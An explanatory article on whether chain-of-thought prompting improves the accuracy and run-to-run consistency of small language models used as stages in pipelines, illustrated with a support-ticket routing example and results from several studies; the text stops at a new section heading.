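# Chain-of-thought prompting of small models inside pipelines, and its effect on output quality and consistency

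## What a pipeline stage is and what step-by-step prompting asks of it

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives an answer. People first used it on single questions, such as arithmetic word problems. It has since spread into pipelines, which are programs that pass a task through several model calls in a planned order, with each call using what earlier calls produced. Builders often give these calls to small, cheap models, and they often add an instruction such as "think step by step", hoping the output will be right more often or vary less from one run to the next. The instruction can make the output more accurate without making it more consistent.

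### How a language model produces text

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude models (Anthropic, *Glossary*). *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with the phrase "so long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response. Everything the model has written is therefore part of the input for what it writes next, and step-by-step prompting depends on this.

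There are several ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first produces a raw score *u* for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature *τ* before turning them into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / *τ*)

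In the four-word example, Jurafsky and Martin show the probability of "all" rising from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same text every time for the same input. Hosted services are less consistent, and Anthropic's glossary warns developers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

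A prompt is the text a person or program gives the model to start from. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, may continue a prompt without following its instructions. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that received "Translate to French: The small dog" and produced "The small dog crossed the road." Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on many thousands of requests paired with suitable responses, until it follows requests in general. Pipelines need instruction-tuned models because their prompts consist mostly of instructions.

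### Stages and the small models that run them

A stage is one model call in a pipeline, with a defined input and a defined output. *PARM* (2026) describes pipelines as chains of model components that each handle one part of the work, such as interpreting data, generating text or verifying it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which the programmer sets the path in code, from agents, in which the model chooses its own next step. The boundary between the two is loose in practice. A workflow lets the programmer put an ordinary check between two model calls and stop the run if something looks wrong.

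A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The largest models have trillions. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough there to serve one user. As of 2025, the paper considers most models under 10 billion parameters small.

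The paper argues for small models because most model calls in an automated system are narrow and repetitive, and so use only a small part of what a large general model can do. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times more efficient to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and arithmetic operations. A small model can also run on its owner's hardware. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, give privacy, offline use and cost as reasons to do this, and a business that holds customer records might care most about privacy. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases.

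The position paper records the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any language task, because it has a better general grasp of language. Prajapati and Mohite worry more specifically that pipeline designers tend to assume a model follows instructions reliably, produces structured output every time and keeps track of a long prompt. Those assumptions may hold for models above 100 billion parameters but fail at 7 billion.

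This second worry is serious because a program or another model reads the stage's output. A person who asks a chatbot which department should handle a late parcel can understand "That sounds like one for the shipping team!", but a program that expects one of four exact labels will find none of them in that sentence, even though the answer is correct. An output from which the receiving program cannot read a valid answer is called a parse failure.

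Prajapati and Mohite describe how such a failure spreads from one role to the next. Their pipeline gives five roles (refiner, planner, worker, checker and judge) to a single 7-billion-parameter model, and in one version each role has to write its output as JSON, a text format that stores named values inside braces. Sometimes the model left out a bracket or added a comment outside the braces. The program then passed the raw text, a mix of JSON fragments and prose, to the next role. By the third or fourth role, the work had strayed far from the original question.

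An output in a valid format can still be unusable to the next stage, though. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) distinguishes whether a program can parse an output from whether the output gives the next stage enough to work with. A record with an empty order number is valid JSON, but a stage that has to look up the order can't use it.

### A support-ticket pipeline

Suppose that an online shop receives this message:

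> Order 48213 was due on 3 November. It is now the 17th, and the tracking page has not moved for a week. Where is my parcel? If you can't tell me by Friday I want my money back.

The shop handles such tickets with a four-stage pipeline, and a small instruction-tuned model runs every stage.

1. **Extract the facts.** The model turns the message into a JSON record with the order number, the due date, the problem and any deadline the customer sets. Code uses the order number to fetch the shipping record.
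2. **Assign a category.** The model chooses one of four labels: `order_tracking`, `refund`, `complaint` or `other`. Code uses the label to decide which policy text and which reply template to load.
3. **Draft a reply.** The model writes to the customer, using the ticket, the facts, the shipping record and the policy text. A person will eventually read this output, but the fourth stage gets it first.
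4. **Check the reply.** The model compares the draft with the facts and the policy, then outputs `send` or `hold`. Code sends the reply or puts it in a queue for a member of staff.

An error in an early stage changes the input to later stages. If the second stage outputs `refund` for this ticket, the code loads the refund policy, and the third stage may write a fluent, polite letter about a refund even though the customer asked where the parcel was.

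### One stage, two prompts

The category stage can run on a prompt that calls for a direct answer, meaning an output with no written reasoning before it:

```
Assign the ticket to exactly one of these categories:
order_tracking, refund, complaint, other.
Reply with the category name and nothing else.

Ticket: [text of the ticket]
Facts: [record from the first stage]
```

A sample output:

```
order_tracking
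```

The chain-of-thought version changes only the instruction about how to respond:

```
Assign the ticket to exactly one of these categories:
order_tracking, refund, complaint, other.
Think step by step about what the customer is asking for.
Then write a last line with "Category:" and the category name.
```

Ticket: [text of the ticket]
Facts: [record from the first stage]
```

A sample output:

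```
The parcel is two weeks late and the tracking page has not changed.
The customer asks where it is. They also mention a refund, but only
if nobody can locate the parcel by Friday, so the refund is not the
request yet.
Category: order_tracking
```

The samples end in the same label on purpose, because invented examples can't show whether reasoning makes the right label more likely. That has to be tested in experiments. The second prompt requires the model to write something relevant about the ticket, arrive at one category, stop reasoning, and put the label where the program will look for it. The response is also longer, at about 70 tokens of 3.5 characters each, compared with about four tokens for the direct answer. The model produces tokens one after another, so the extra tokens make the stage slower and more expensive.

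In the second output, the model writes the reasoning before the label, so the reasoning can affect the label's probabilities. An explanation written after the label could not affect them.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a general procedure that fits both prompts. A program wraps a question *q* in an instruction to make a prompt *I*(*q*), the model generates an output *y*, and a function then extracts the answer, *a* = extract(*y*). Extraction is nearly trivial for a direct answer, but with a chain of thought the function first has to find where the answer is. In the sample above, the word "refund" appears in the reasoning, so a program that searched for the first category name would return `refund` and send the ticket the wrong way, even though the model had labelled it correctly.

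Real systems use much the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide for developers, has a prompt that tells the model to write its reasoning in one pair of tags and the category in another. The guide recommends Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's fastest and cheapest current model, whose parameter count Anthropic has not published. The code searches for each pair of tags separately, so a pipeline can route the ticket on the category alone. The code returns an empty string if it finds no category tags, which could happen if the model omits them or if its reasoning runs past the code's 2,048-token limit on the response. Tags are one of several ways to separate reasoning from output.

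### Instructions and worked examples

The prompt above uses only an instruction to get the model to reason. The other common method, used in the first chain-of-thought experiments in 2022, is to put worked examples in the prompt. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes these examples as triples of input, reasoning and output, whereas the examples in an ordinary prompt are pairs of input and output. In the paper's arithmetic example, the input is a question about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The reasoning is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and 5 + 6 = 11, and the output is 11. Given a few such examples, the model tends to write its own reasoning for a new question.

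For the category stage, a worked example might look like this:

```
Ticket: The kettle you sent has a crack in it. Please return my money.
Reasoning: The kettle arrived, so delivery is not the issue. The
customer asks for money back.
Category: refund
```

Prompts with examples are called few-shot prompts, and those without are called zero-shot. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting can add as little as "Let's think step by step." This instruction takes almost no effort to write and works for any task, but it doesn't specify how long the reasoning should be or what it should cover. Worked examples take more effort to write and lengthen every prompt, but they show the length, the style and the exact form of the last line, which is valuable when a program has to read that line. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that examples in prompts generally help more by showing the task and its format than by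 supplying correct answers. A builder can also use both methods at once. Anthropic's ticket prompt combines an explicit instruction to reason first with a series of example tickets, each with a sentence of reasoning before its category.

Neither method changes the model's parameters. Thinking modes, by contrast, are reasoning behaviours that developers train into some models and users can switch on or off. A model with its thinking mode on may write a long chain even if the prompt never mentions steps, so adding "think step by step" to its prompt tests something different from adding it for a model without that training.

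### Quality and consistency

Quality is whether the output is right. For the category stage, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of test tickets on which the stage's label matches the one a person marked as correct. Consistency is whether the stage gives the same output when it runs again on the same input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the two separately. Its consistency score for the outcome of a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails.

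A stage's output can be wrong in more than one way, so it helps to have a measure that looks at the output itself. Run-to-run agreement is the probability that two runs of the same stage on the same input give the same final output. If runs are independent, it equals the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible output. Here are four imaginary versions of the category stage, all working on the ticket about order 48213, for which `order_tracking` is correct:

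| Output over many runs | Accuracy | Outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)² | Run-to-run agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always `order_tracking` | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Always `refund` | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| `order_tracking` 80%, `refund` 20% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| `refund` 50%, `complaint` 50% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

The stage that always outputs `refund` is perfectly consistent but always wrong. A builder who compared ten runs would find the error only by checking them against the correct label. The 80% version is much better for customers but looks worse on both measures of consistency. The two measures can differ, as in the last row, where every run fails, so the outcome never varies, but the ticket still goes to a different place from one run to the next.

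Practical guides sometimes use "consistency" more broadly. An earlier version of Anthropic's ticket guide defines "classification consistency" as how consistently the model classifies similar tickets over time, with a target of 95% or more, and lists routing accuracy as a separate criterion. Similar tickets can be worded differently, however, and Rabanser and colleagues classify sensitivity to rewording as a matter of robustness. A stage can give one message the same label on every run, yet change the label when the customer phrases the complaint another way.

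With chain-of-thought prompting, the builder also has to choose whether to compare the reasoning from each run or only the final answer. Two runs that reason in different words but both end in `order_tracking` agree, because the program discards the reasoning. Agreement is harder to judge at the drafting stage, where two replies can differ in every sentence and both correctly tell the customer where the parcel is. The builder therefore has to compare the content of the replies rather than their exact wording, for instance by checking whether both promise a refund by the same date.

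## The original experiments, model size and instruction tuning

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a language model to write out its reasoning mostly trained it to do so. Experiments that year showed that a prompt could be enough, and that writing out the steps made large models much more accurate at school arithmetic and some other tasks. The large gains came from models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, while most models under 10 billion gained nothing or did slightly worse. Small models have improved a lot since then, and the ones used in pipelines are nearly always instruction-tuned. The 2022 results therefore explain where the habit of asking for steps came from, but they don't show whether it helps a small model in a pipeline today.

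### Worked examples with reasoning

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of few-shot prompt containing the same solved arithmetic problems. The baseline prompt gave only the answer to each problem, while the chain-of-thought prompt included a few sentences of working before each answer. The team wrote the working by hand, without testing different wordings to see which scored best. It used the same eight examples for four of its five arithmetic benchmarks and a separate set of four for the fifth, which was multiple-choice.

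They ran both prompts on five families of models, using greedy decoding. The hardest benchmark for the baseline prompt was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. These are the accuracies on it, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | Reasoning, then answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
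| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
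| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | undisclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

The GPT-3 sizes are the team's best guess, because OpenAI did not state them for the versions it offered. Those versions were already instruction-tuned, so a lack of instruction tuning can't explain the losses in the three smallest.

How much a large model gained from chain-of-thought prompting depended on the problem. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% both with and without it on a set of problems that need a single operation. On MultiArith, whose problems need several, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. This matters for pipelines because many of their stages are closer to the single-operation problems.

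Wei and colleagues also read the chains behind 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from LaMDA 137B. The reasoning was sound in nearly all of the correct answers. Of the wrong answers, 46% had a chain that was almost right, with a minor error such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors, such as a misunderstanding of the question.

Arithmetic slips are the easiest errors to repair. When ordinary code recalculated the equations in each chain, LaMDA 137B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 17.8%. On MAWPS, an easier benchmark, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 rose from 19.1% to 42.7%, because it could often set up a calculation that it couldn't work out. A pipeline already has code between its stages, so a builder with a similar problem could have the model write the equation and the code calculate the answer.

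### What the control prompts ruled out

A chain of thought differs from a direct answer in several ways at once. It contains an equation, it takes up more tokens, and it may bring relevant knowledge to the surface before the model has to answer. Wei and colleagues wrote a control prompt for each of these explanations. The results for LaMDA 137B, in per cent, were:

| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
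|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 |

In the equation-only prompt, the model wrote only an equation before the answer. This didn't improve results on GSM8K, so the gain from chain-of-thought prompting there can't have come from the equation alone. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong match and 25% more in the second 20. Asked for only an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it correctly worked out 5 points for the second half and 9 in total. On SVAMP, whose problems are simpler, the equation alone brought most of the improvement. A short intermediate note may therefore be enough for a pipeline stage whose task takes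 only a step or two.

The second control replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for every token, so the dots gave it extra calculation without any content. Accuracy stayed at about the baseline, which counts against the idea that extra tokens alone produce the gain. The test is imperfect because an equation is shorter than a full chain of thought, so the dots added less calculation than real reasoning would.

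In the third control, the worked examples gave the answer before the reasoning, and accuracy again stayed near the baseline. If the reasoning had only reminded the model of relevant knowledge, the order shouldn't have mattered much. The model has to write the steps before the answer to benefit from them, which is why the category stage in the support-ticket pipeline puts its label on the last line.

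The wording of the examples mattered less than these other factors, but it still affected accuracy. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA 137B scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions, against 14.3% with the original. A terse version scored 11.1%. All of them beat the 6.5% baseline. On a task about tracking coin flips, changing the writer lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 71.4%.

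### The 100-billion-parameter claim

Wei and colleagues concluded from these results that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models of about 100 billion parameters and harms most models under 10 billion. They wrote that smaller models produced "fluent but illogical chains of thought". For several years, this was the standard reason not to ask a small model to reason in steps.

The results in the paper's table are more mixed than its conclusion suggests. PaLM 62B, though well below the supposed size threshold, more than tripled its accuracy on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting. The losses on GSM8K were only a point or two, in smaller models that had solved almost none of the problems to begin with and so had little accuracy to lose. Some small models gained on other tasks. PaLM 8B went from 26.2% to 30.5% on MAWPS, and from 55.1% to 75.2% on judging whether a sentence about sport was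 plausible.

The team gave three reasons why small models failed. The models were bad at arithmetic. They also failed at simple symbolic tasks, such as joining the last letters of two names, even when the examples showed exactly which steps to copy. And they often didn't produce a final answer that a program could read, because they repeated themselves or reasoned without reaching a conclusion.

That last reason describes a parse failure, a familiar problem in pipelines. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 20.6% to 0.9%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 0.9% almost certainly means that most of the outputs contained no readable yes or no.

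The appendix compares PaLM's errors at 62 billion parameters with its errors at 540 billion. In one problem, someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. Both models wrote chains that read smoothly, but the smaller one multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. The team read 45 errors by the smaller model, and the larger model corrected a good share of every kind.

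Wei and colleagues cautioned that model size tends to go together with other factors, such as the amount of training. This mattered because small models trained later do much better. In *MACoT*, Tang and Zhao (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, as a baseline for their own method. It scored 91.4% on GSM8K, while PaLM had scored 56.9% with 77 times as many parameters. The smaller model used an average of 773 tokens per problem across their benchmarks, so it was evidently writing out its work.

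A model that scores well with reasoning might have scored as well without it, so testing whether reasoning helps requires measuring direct answers too. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* and found large gains on arithmetic among 29 models of at most 35 billion parameters. Whether the larger of these models gained more depended on how the team obtained the direct answers. The 100-billion-parameter figure is best read as a description of the models that existed in 2022.

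### "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues always supplied worked examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model would also reason without them if the prompt started its answer with "Let's think step by step." Most pipeline prompts now copy this version.

The original zero-shot method was already a small pipeline, with one call to the model for reasoning and a second to extract the answer. The first prompt contained the question and the opening sentence of a response, and the model continued with its reasoning. The second prompt contained all of that text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the answer. A short program then took the first number or option letter from the model's output. Prompts with worked examples don't need the second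 call, because the examples show the model how to state its answer.

The main experiments used text-davinci-002, the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model. Adding the sentence raised its MultiArith score from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, it scored 10.4% without the sentence and 40.7% with it. PaLM 540B went from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Prompting text-davinci-002 with eight hand-written examples that included reasoning worked better still, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

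Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different sentences on MultiArith, including some that had nothing to do with reasoning:

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| No added sentence | 17.7 |

Adding an irrelevant sentence didn't help, so the gain came from inviting the model to reason and not just from adding text. But two sentences with almost the same meaning could produce scores 20 points apart. These figures come only from text-davinci-002, and there is no particular reason to think that the best sentence for that model is the best one for another.

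The method helped less on commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Sometimes the model reasoned sensibly but gave several options instead of one. Asked what would be necessary for getting in shape, it ended with "B, C, and D". A program that expects one letter would have to pick one arbitrarily or fail. In arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept going, and changed it to a wrong one.

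On model size, Kojima and colleagues agreed with the earlier study. They tested 17 models, from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters. With the added sentence, none of the small ones got more than a few per cent of MultiArith right:

| Model | Without the sentence (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| T0, 11 billion, instruction-tuned | 2.8 | 3.2 |
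| text-curie-001, instruction-tuned | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| text-davinci-001, instruction-tuned | 8.0 | 47.8 |

Instruction tuning was associated with a much larger gain from chain-of-thought prompting in the largest models, but it didn't help the small models of the time. Those models couldn't solve the problems with or without an instruction to reason, so they had little ability for the instruction to elicit.

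### What instruction tuning changed

A different problem appeared once small models had become competent. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) tested small models that write code, comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. They began each task with the Python comment "# Think step by step before implementing". The baseline was the same task without the comment.

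Their main benchmark was HumanEval, which has 164 tasks. Each one gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model's code passes only if it succeeds on a set of tests. The team used greedy decoding and allowed at most 512 tokens per output. These are the shares of tasks passed, in per cent:

| Model | Version | No added line | Step-by-step line | Change |
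|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | base | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | base | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | base | 9.1 | 6.7 | −2.4 |
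| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | base | 31.1 | 24.4 | −6.7 |

The same line helped the base version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and harmed the tuned one. With it, the tuned model solved 25 fewer of the 164 HumanEval tasks, which is far too many to be chance. The drop was smaller on two other sets of programming tasks, at 3.6 points on MBPP and 2.6 on LiveCodeBench, and the LiveCodeBench drop could be chance. On HumanEval, the difference was one task for the tuned 7B model and four for the 14B model, too few to show an effect in either direction. The scores of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which is about the same size as the smallest Qwen model, barely changed in either the base or the tuned version.

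Most pipelines use the tuned versions, so the second row of the table should worry anyone building one. The first row is doubtful evidence that chain-of-thought prompting helps base models. The developers' own *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives HumanEval scores of 43.9%, 61.6% and 64.0% for the three base models. Ghoshal and colleagues got 9.8%, 17.7% and 15.9% without the added line, and even with it the scores stayed well below the developers' figures. Something about the set-up evidently lowered the base models' scores, and the added line may have offset part of that effect.

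The base model's output also doesn't look much like reasoning. With the step-by-step line, the 1.5B base model's average output fell from 317 tokens to 253. The team compared 12 different lines on half of HumanEval, where the step-by-step line raised this model's score from 4.9% to 15.9%. A line that has nothing to do with thinking in steps, "# Use type hints throughout", raised it more, to 22.0%. Type hints are labels in the code for the kind of data that a function accepts.

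### Where the lost accuracy went

Adding an instruction to think to the prompt increased the tuned 1.5B model's average output from 227 tokens to 339. The share of outputs that hit the 512-token limit before completing a block of code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%, and all of those outputs failed.

The obvious explanation is that the model ran out of room, and a builder could fix that with a higher limit. But it covers only part of the loss. Since truncated outputs always failed, the overall accuracy is

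accuracy = (share of outputs not truncated) × (accuracy among those outputs)

Without the line, 98.8% of programs fitted within the limit and 66.7% of those were correct, giving an accuracy of 65.9%. With it, the figures were 90.9% and 52.3%, giving 47.5%. These accuracies differ from those in the table above by two or three tasks, too few to affect the argument. If only the truncation had changed, accuracy would have fallen by about 5 points, which Ghoshal and colleagues put at roughly a third of the total loss. The rest came from programs that fitted within the limit but were wrong.

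Even if every truncated output under the step-by-step line had passed when allowed to finish, accuracy would have been 49.4% + 9.1% = 58.5%, about 6 points below the 64.6% that the model scored without the line. A higher output limit would probably have helped, but it couldn't have closed the gap.

The tuned DeepSeek model's token counts fit the same explanation. Its outputs grew by only 2 tokens on average, and its accuracy hardly changed. It seems to have written the same kind of code with or without the line.

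Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the examples used for instruction tuning. A base model's training data contains many comments above code, so the model may treat the added line as one more of them. A model tuned on chatty answers, with explanations around the code, may treat the line as a request for more explanation, which then competes with the code. The technical report describes tuning the Qwen models on tens of millions of rough examples, then on millions of better ones, then in a further round that favoured code which passed its tests or which another model preferred. The description doesn't show how much explanatory prose the examples contained. The suggestion is plausible, but nobody outside the two developers can check it against the training data.

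### What the coding study leaves unproved

The harm appeared clearly in only one tuned model. The other small tuned model, from DeepSeek, wasn't significantly affected. Base models don't always gain either. CodeLlama-7B lost 6.7 points, and the team did not test its tuned version. The study shows that telling a small tuned model to think can seriously harm its performance, but it included only two tuned models under 2 billion parameters, which is too few to establish how often this happens.

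The wording was also unusual. A pipeline prompt normally gives its instruction in plain sentences and states where the answer should go, as the ticket prompt does with its "Category:" line. Here the instruction was a one-line comment attached to a programming task, and its wording affected the score. In the comparison of 12 lines, the tuned Qwen model scored 47.6% with no line, 34.1% with the step-by-step line, and 48.8% with "# Plan your solution before coding". If reasoning before coding were harmful in itself, the request for a plan should have lowered the score too, unless the model did not follow it.

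The study used greedy decoding with one output per task, so it measured quality but not consistency. In a pipeline stage that samples at a higher temperature, the added line might reduce accuracy more or less than it did under greedy decoding, and agreement between runs might rise or fall. Ghoshal and colleagues acknowledge that sampling might change which lines work best.

They also built a tool to choose among the 12 lines for each task. It uses the numbers inside the model's early layers, as the model processes the prompt, to predict which line will lead to code that passes. In seven of eight settings it did about as well as the best single line, and in one of the eight it significantly beat the step-by-step line. To train the tool, a builder first has to run all 12 lines on tasks with known answers. That test is well worth running, but it already shows which single line works best, so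 the tool adds little for a stage that does one narrow job.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) points to another way tuning makes models depend on their prompts. It compared base and tuned models on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompts. Without worked examples, the base models consistently did better, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama3-70B, which is not a small model. The tuned models matched or beat them only when the prompt contained worked examples. Because all the models had chain-of-thought prompts, the study doesn't show that reasoning lowered accuracy. It suggests that a builder who finds no benefit from "think step by step" in a tuned model should try a few worked examples before giving up on reasoning.

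### When a large model writes the chains

A convenient way to get worked examples is to have a large model write them. Developers do something similar on a bigger scale when they fine-tune a small model on a large one's chains of thought, training its parameters further until it reasons in the same way. They hope the small model will pick up the large one's ability as well as its style.

Fine-tuning a small model on a large model's reasoning can reduce its accuracy. Tang and Zhao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions to 1,879 mathematics problems. In one version, the solutions were long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason at length. The small model learned to write like the large one, and its average output grew from 773 tokens to 4,972, but its average accuracy across nine benchmarks fell from 46.8% to 42.2%.

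Long chains from models like R1 contain a lot of self-checking, such as "Wait, let me check the steps above". A strong model can use these checks to catch mistakes. Tang and Zhao argue that a small model learns to write such sentences without being able to do the checking, and they show a case where it abandons a correct line of reasoning right after writing one. Large models also tend to take bigger steps, and a small model that imitates them may skip something it needed to work out.

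Their own method, MACoT, produces chains that are meant to suit the small model. It is a pipeline with six roles:

1. One model rewrites the official solution as a series of small steps, and another checks it. If three attempts in a row fail the check, the pipeline drops the problem.
2. Three copies of a third role list what the problem gives, what it asks for, which area of mathematics it belongs to and which techniques might help. They score one another's lists, and the pipeline keeps the items on which they agree.
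3. A coordinator pairs a "student" with a "teacher". The student writes the reasoning, and the teacher confirms or corrects it.

DeepSeek-V3, a large model, plays every role except the student. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that later learns from the chains, plays the student, so much of the text is in wording that the small model would have used anyway.

After fine-tuning on these chains, the small model averaged 50.0% and used 745 tokens per problem. Both versions used the same problems and training settings, so the difference in results came from the chains, at least under those settings. Longer training might have improved the results from the R1 chains, since fewer than 2,000 examples may not be enough to learn a style that runs to 5,000 tokens.

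Results also varied across the tests behind these averages. The version trained on R1's chains lost about 13 points on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam and about 7 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but almost nothing on GSM8K. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, it rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, close to the MACoT version's 11.7%. That rise is two more correct answers out of 60, but it would make sense if long chains helped mainly on problems that need them, and few stages in a support pipeline involve such problems.

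Tang and Zhao also varied the number of self-checking passages in each chain. One passage worked best, and using two or four lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average across MATH-500 and the 30 AIME problems from 2024. A single AIME answer changes the AIME score by more than 3 points, so these results are weak evidence for an exact number of passages. The large drop from R1's chains is much stronger evidence.

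Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Abilities of Small LLMs with Cognitive Alignment*, also start from the idea that reasoning should fit the model that has to learn it, and report large improvements over other training methods. However, both studies are about fine-tuning, and worked examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters. A small model may handle eight long examples available in its prompt better than a style it has to learn in training. Still, the results are a good reason to test a large model's examples against short ones before using them. One practical way to get short examples is to have the small model write them and a person correct its mistakes.

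### Trained thinking modes

Fine-tuning on chains is also one way to give a model a thinking mode. A prompt that asks for steps relies on what the model has already learned to do with such a request. The results can vary widely. Kojima and colleagues saw a gain of 61 points on MultiArith, while Ghoshal and colleagues saw a loss of 15 on HumanEval. A thinking mode comes from training, usually on problems where a program can check the result, and that training largely determines how long the reasoning is and how much checking it contains. The model fine-tuned on R1's chains wrote about six times as much as before because of its new parameters, not an instruction to think harder.

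Builders also have more control over prompted reasoning than over a built-in thinking mode. They can delete the line that asks for reasoning, or rewrite it to ask for two sentences of reasoning about the customer's request. With a thinking mode, they can often do little more than turn it on or off. Ariel and colleagues report that three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off in their flagship models.

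Switching reasoning mode off doesn't guarantee a direct answer either. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a large commercial model, with the mode off and asked it for only the final answer. It still gave long answers to 76% of the GSM8K questions in their sample, and every long answer checked contained a reasoning step. Many of the open models in their study also reasoned when told not to. Instruction tuning seems to have left these models prone to writing out their reasoning.

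A small model in a pipeline may reason because the prompt asks for it, because its thinking mode is on, or because it tends to do so unprompted. The 2022 experiments and the coding study tested only reasoning that the prompt asked for. If a builder adds "think step by step" to the category stage and nothing improves, the model may already have been reasoning. The quickest way to check is to read the old prompt's outputs or count their tokens, since a bare label takes only a few.

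## How written steps change the answer that follows

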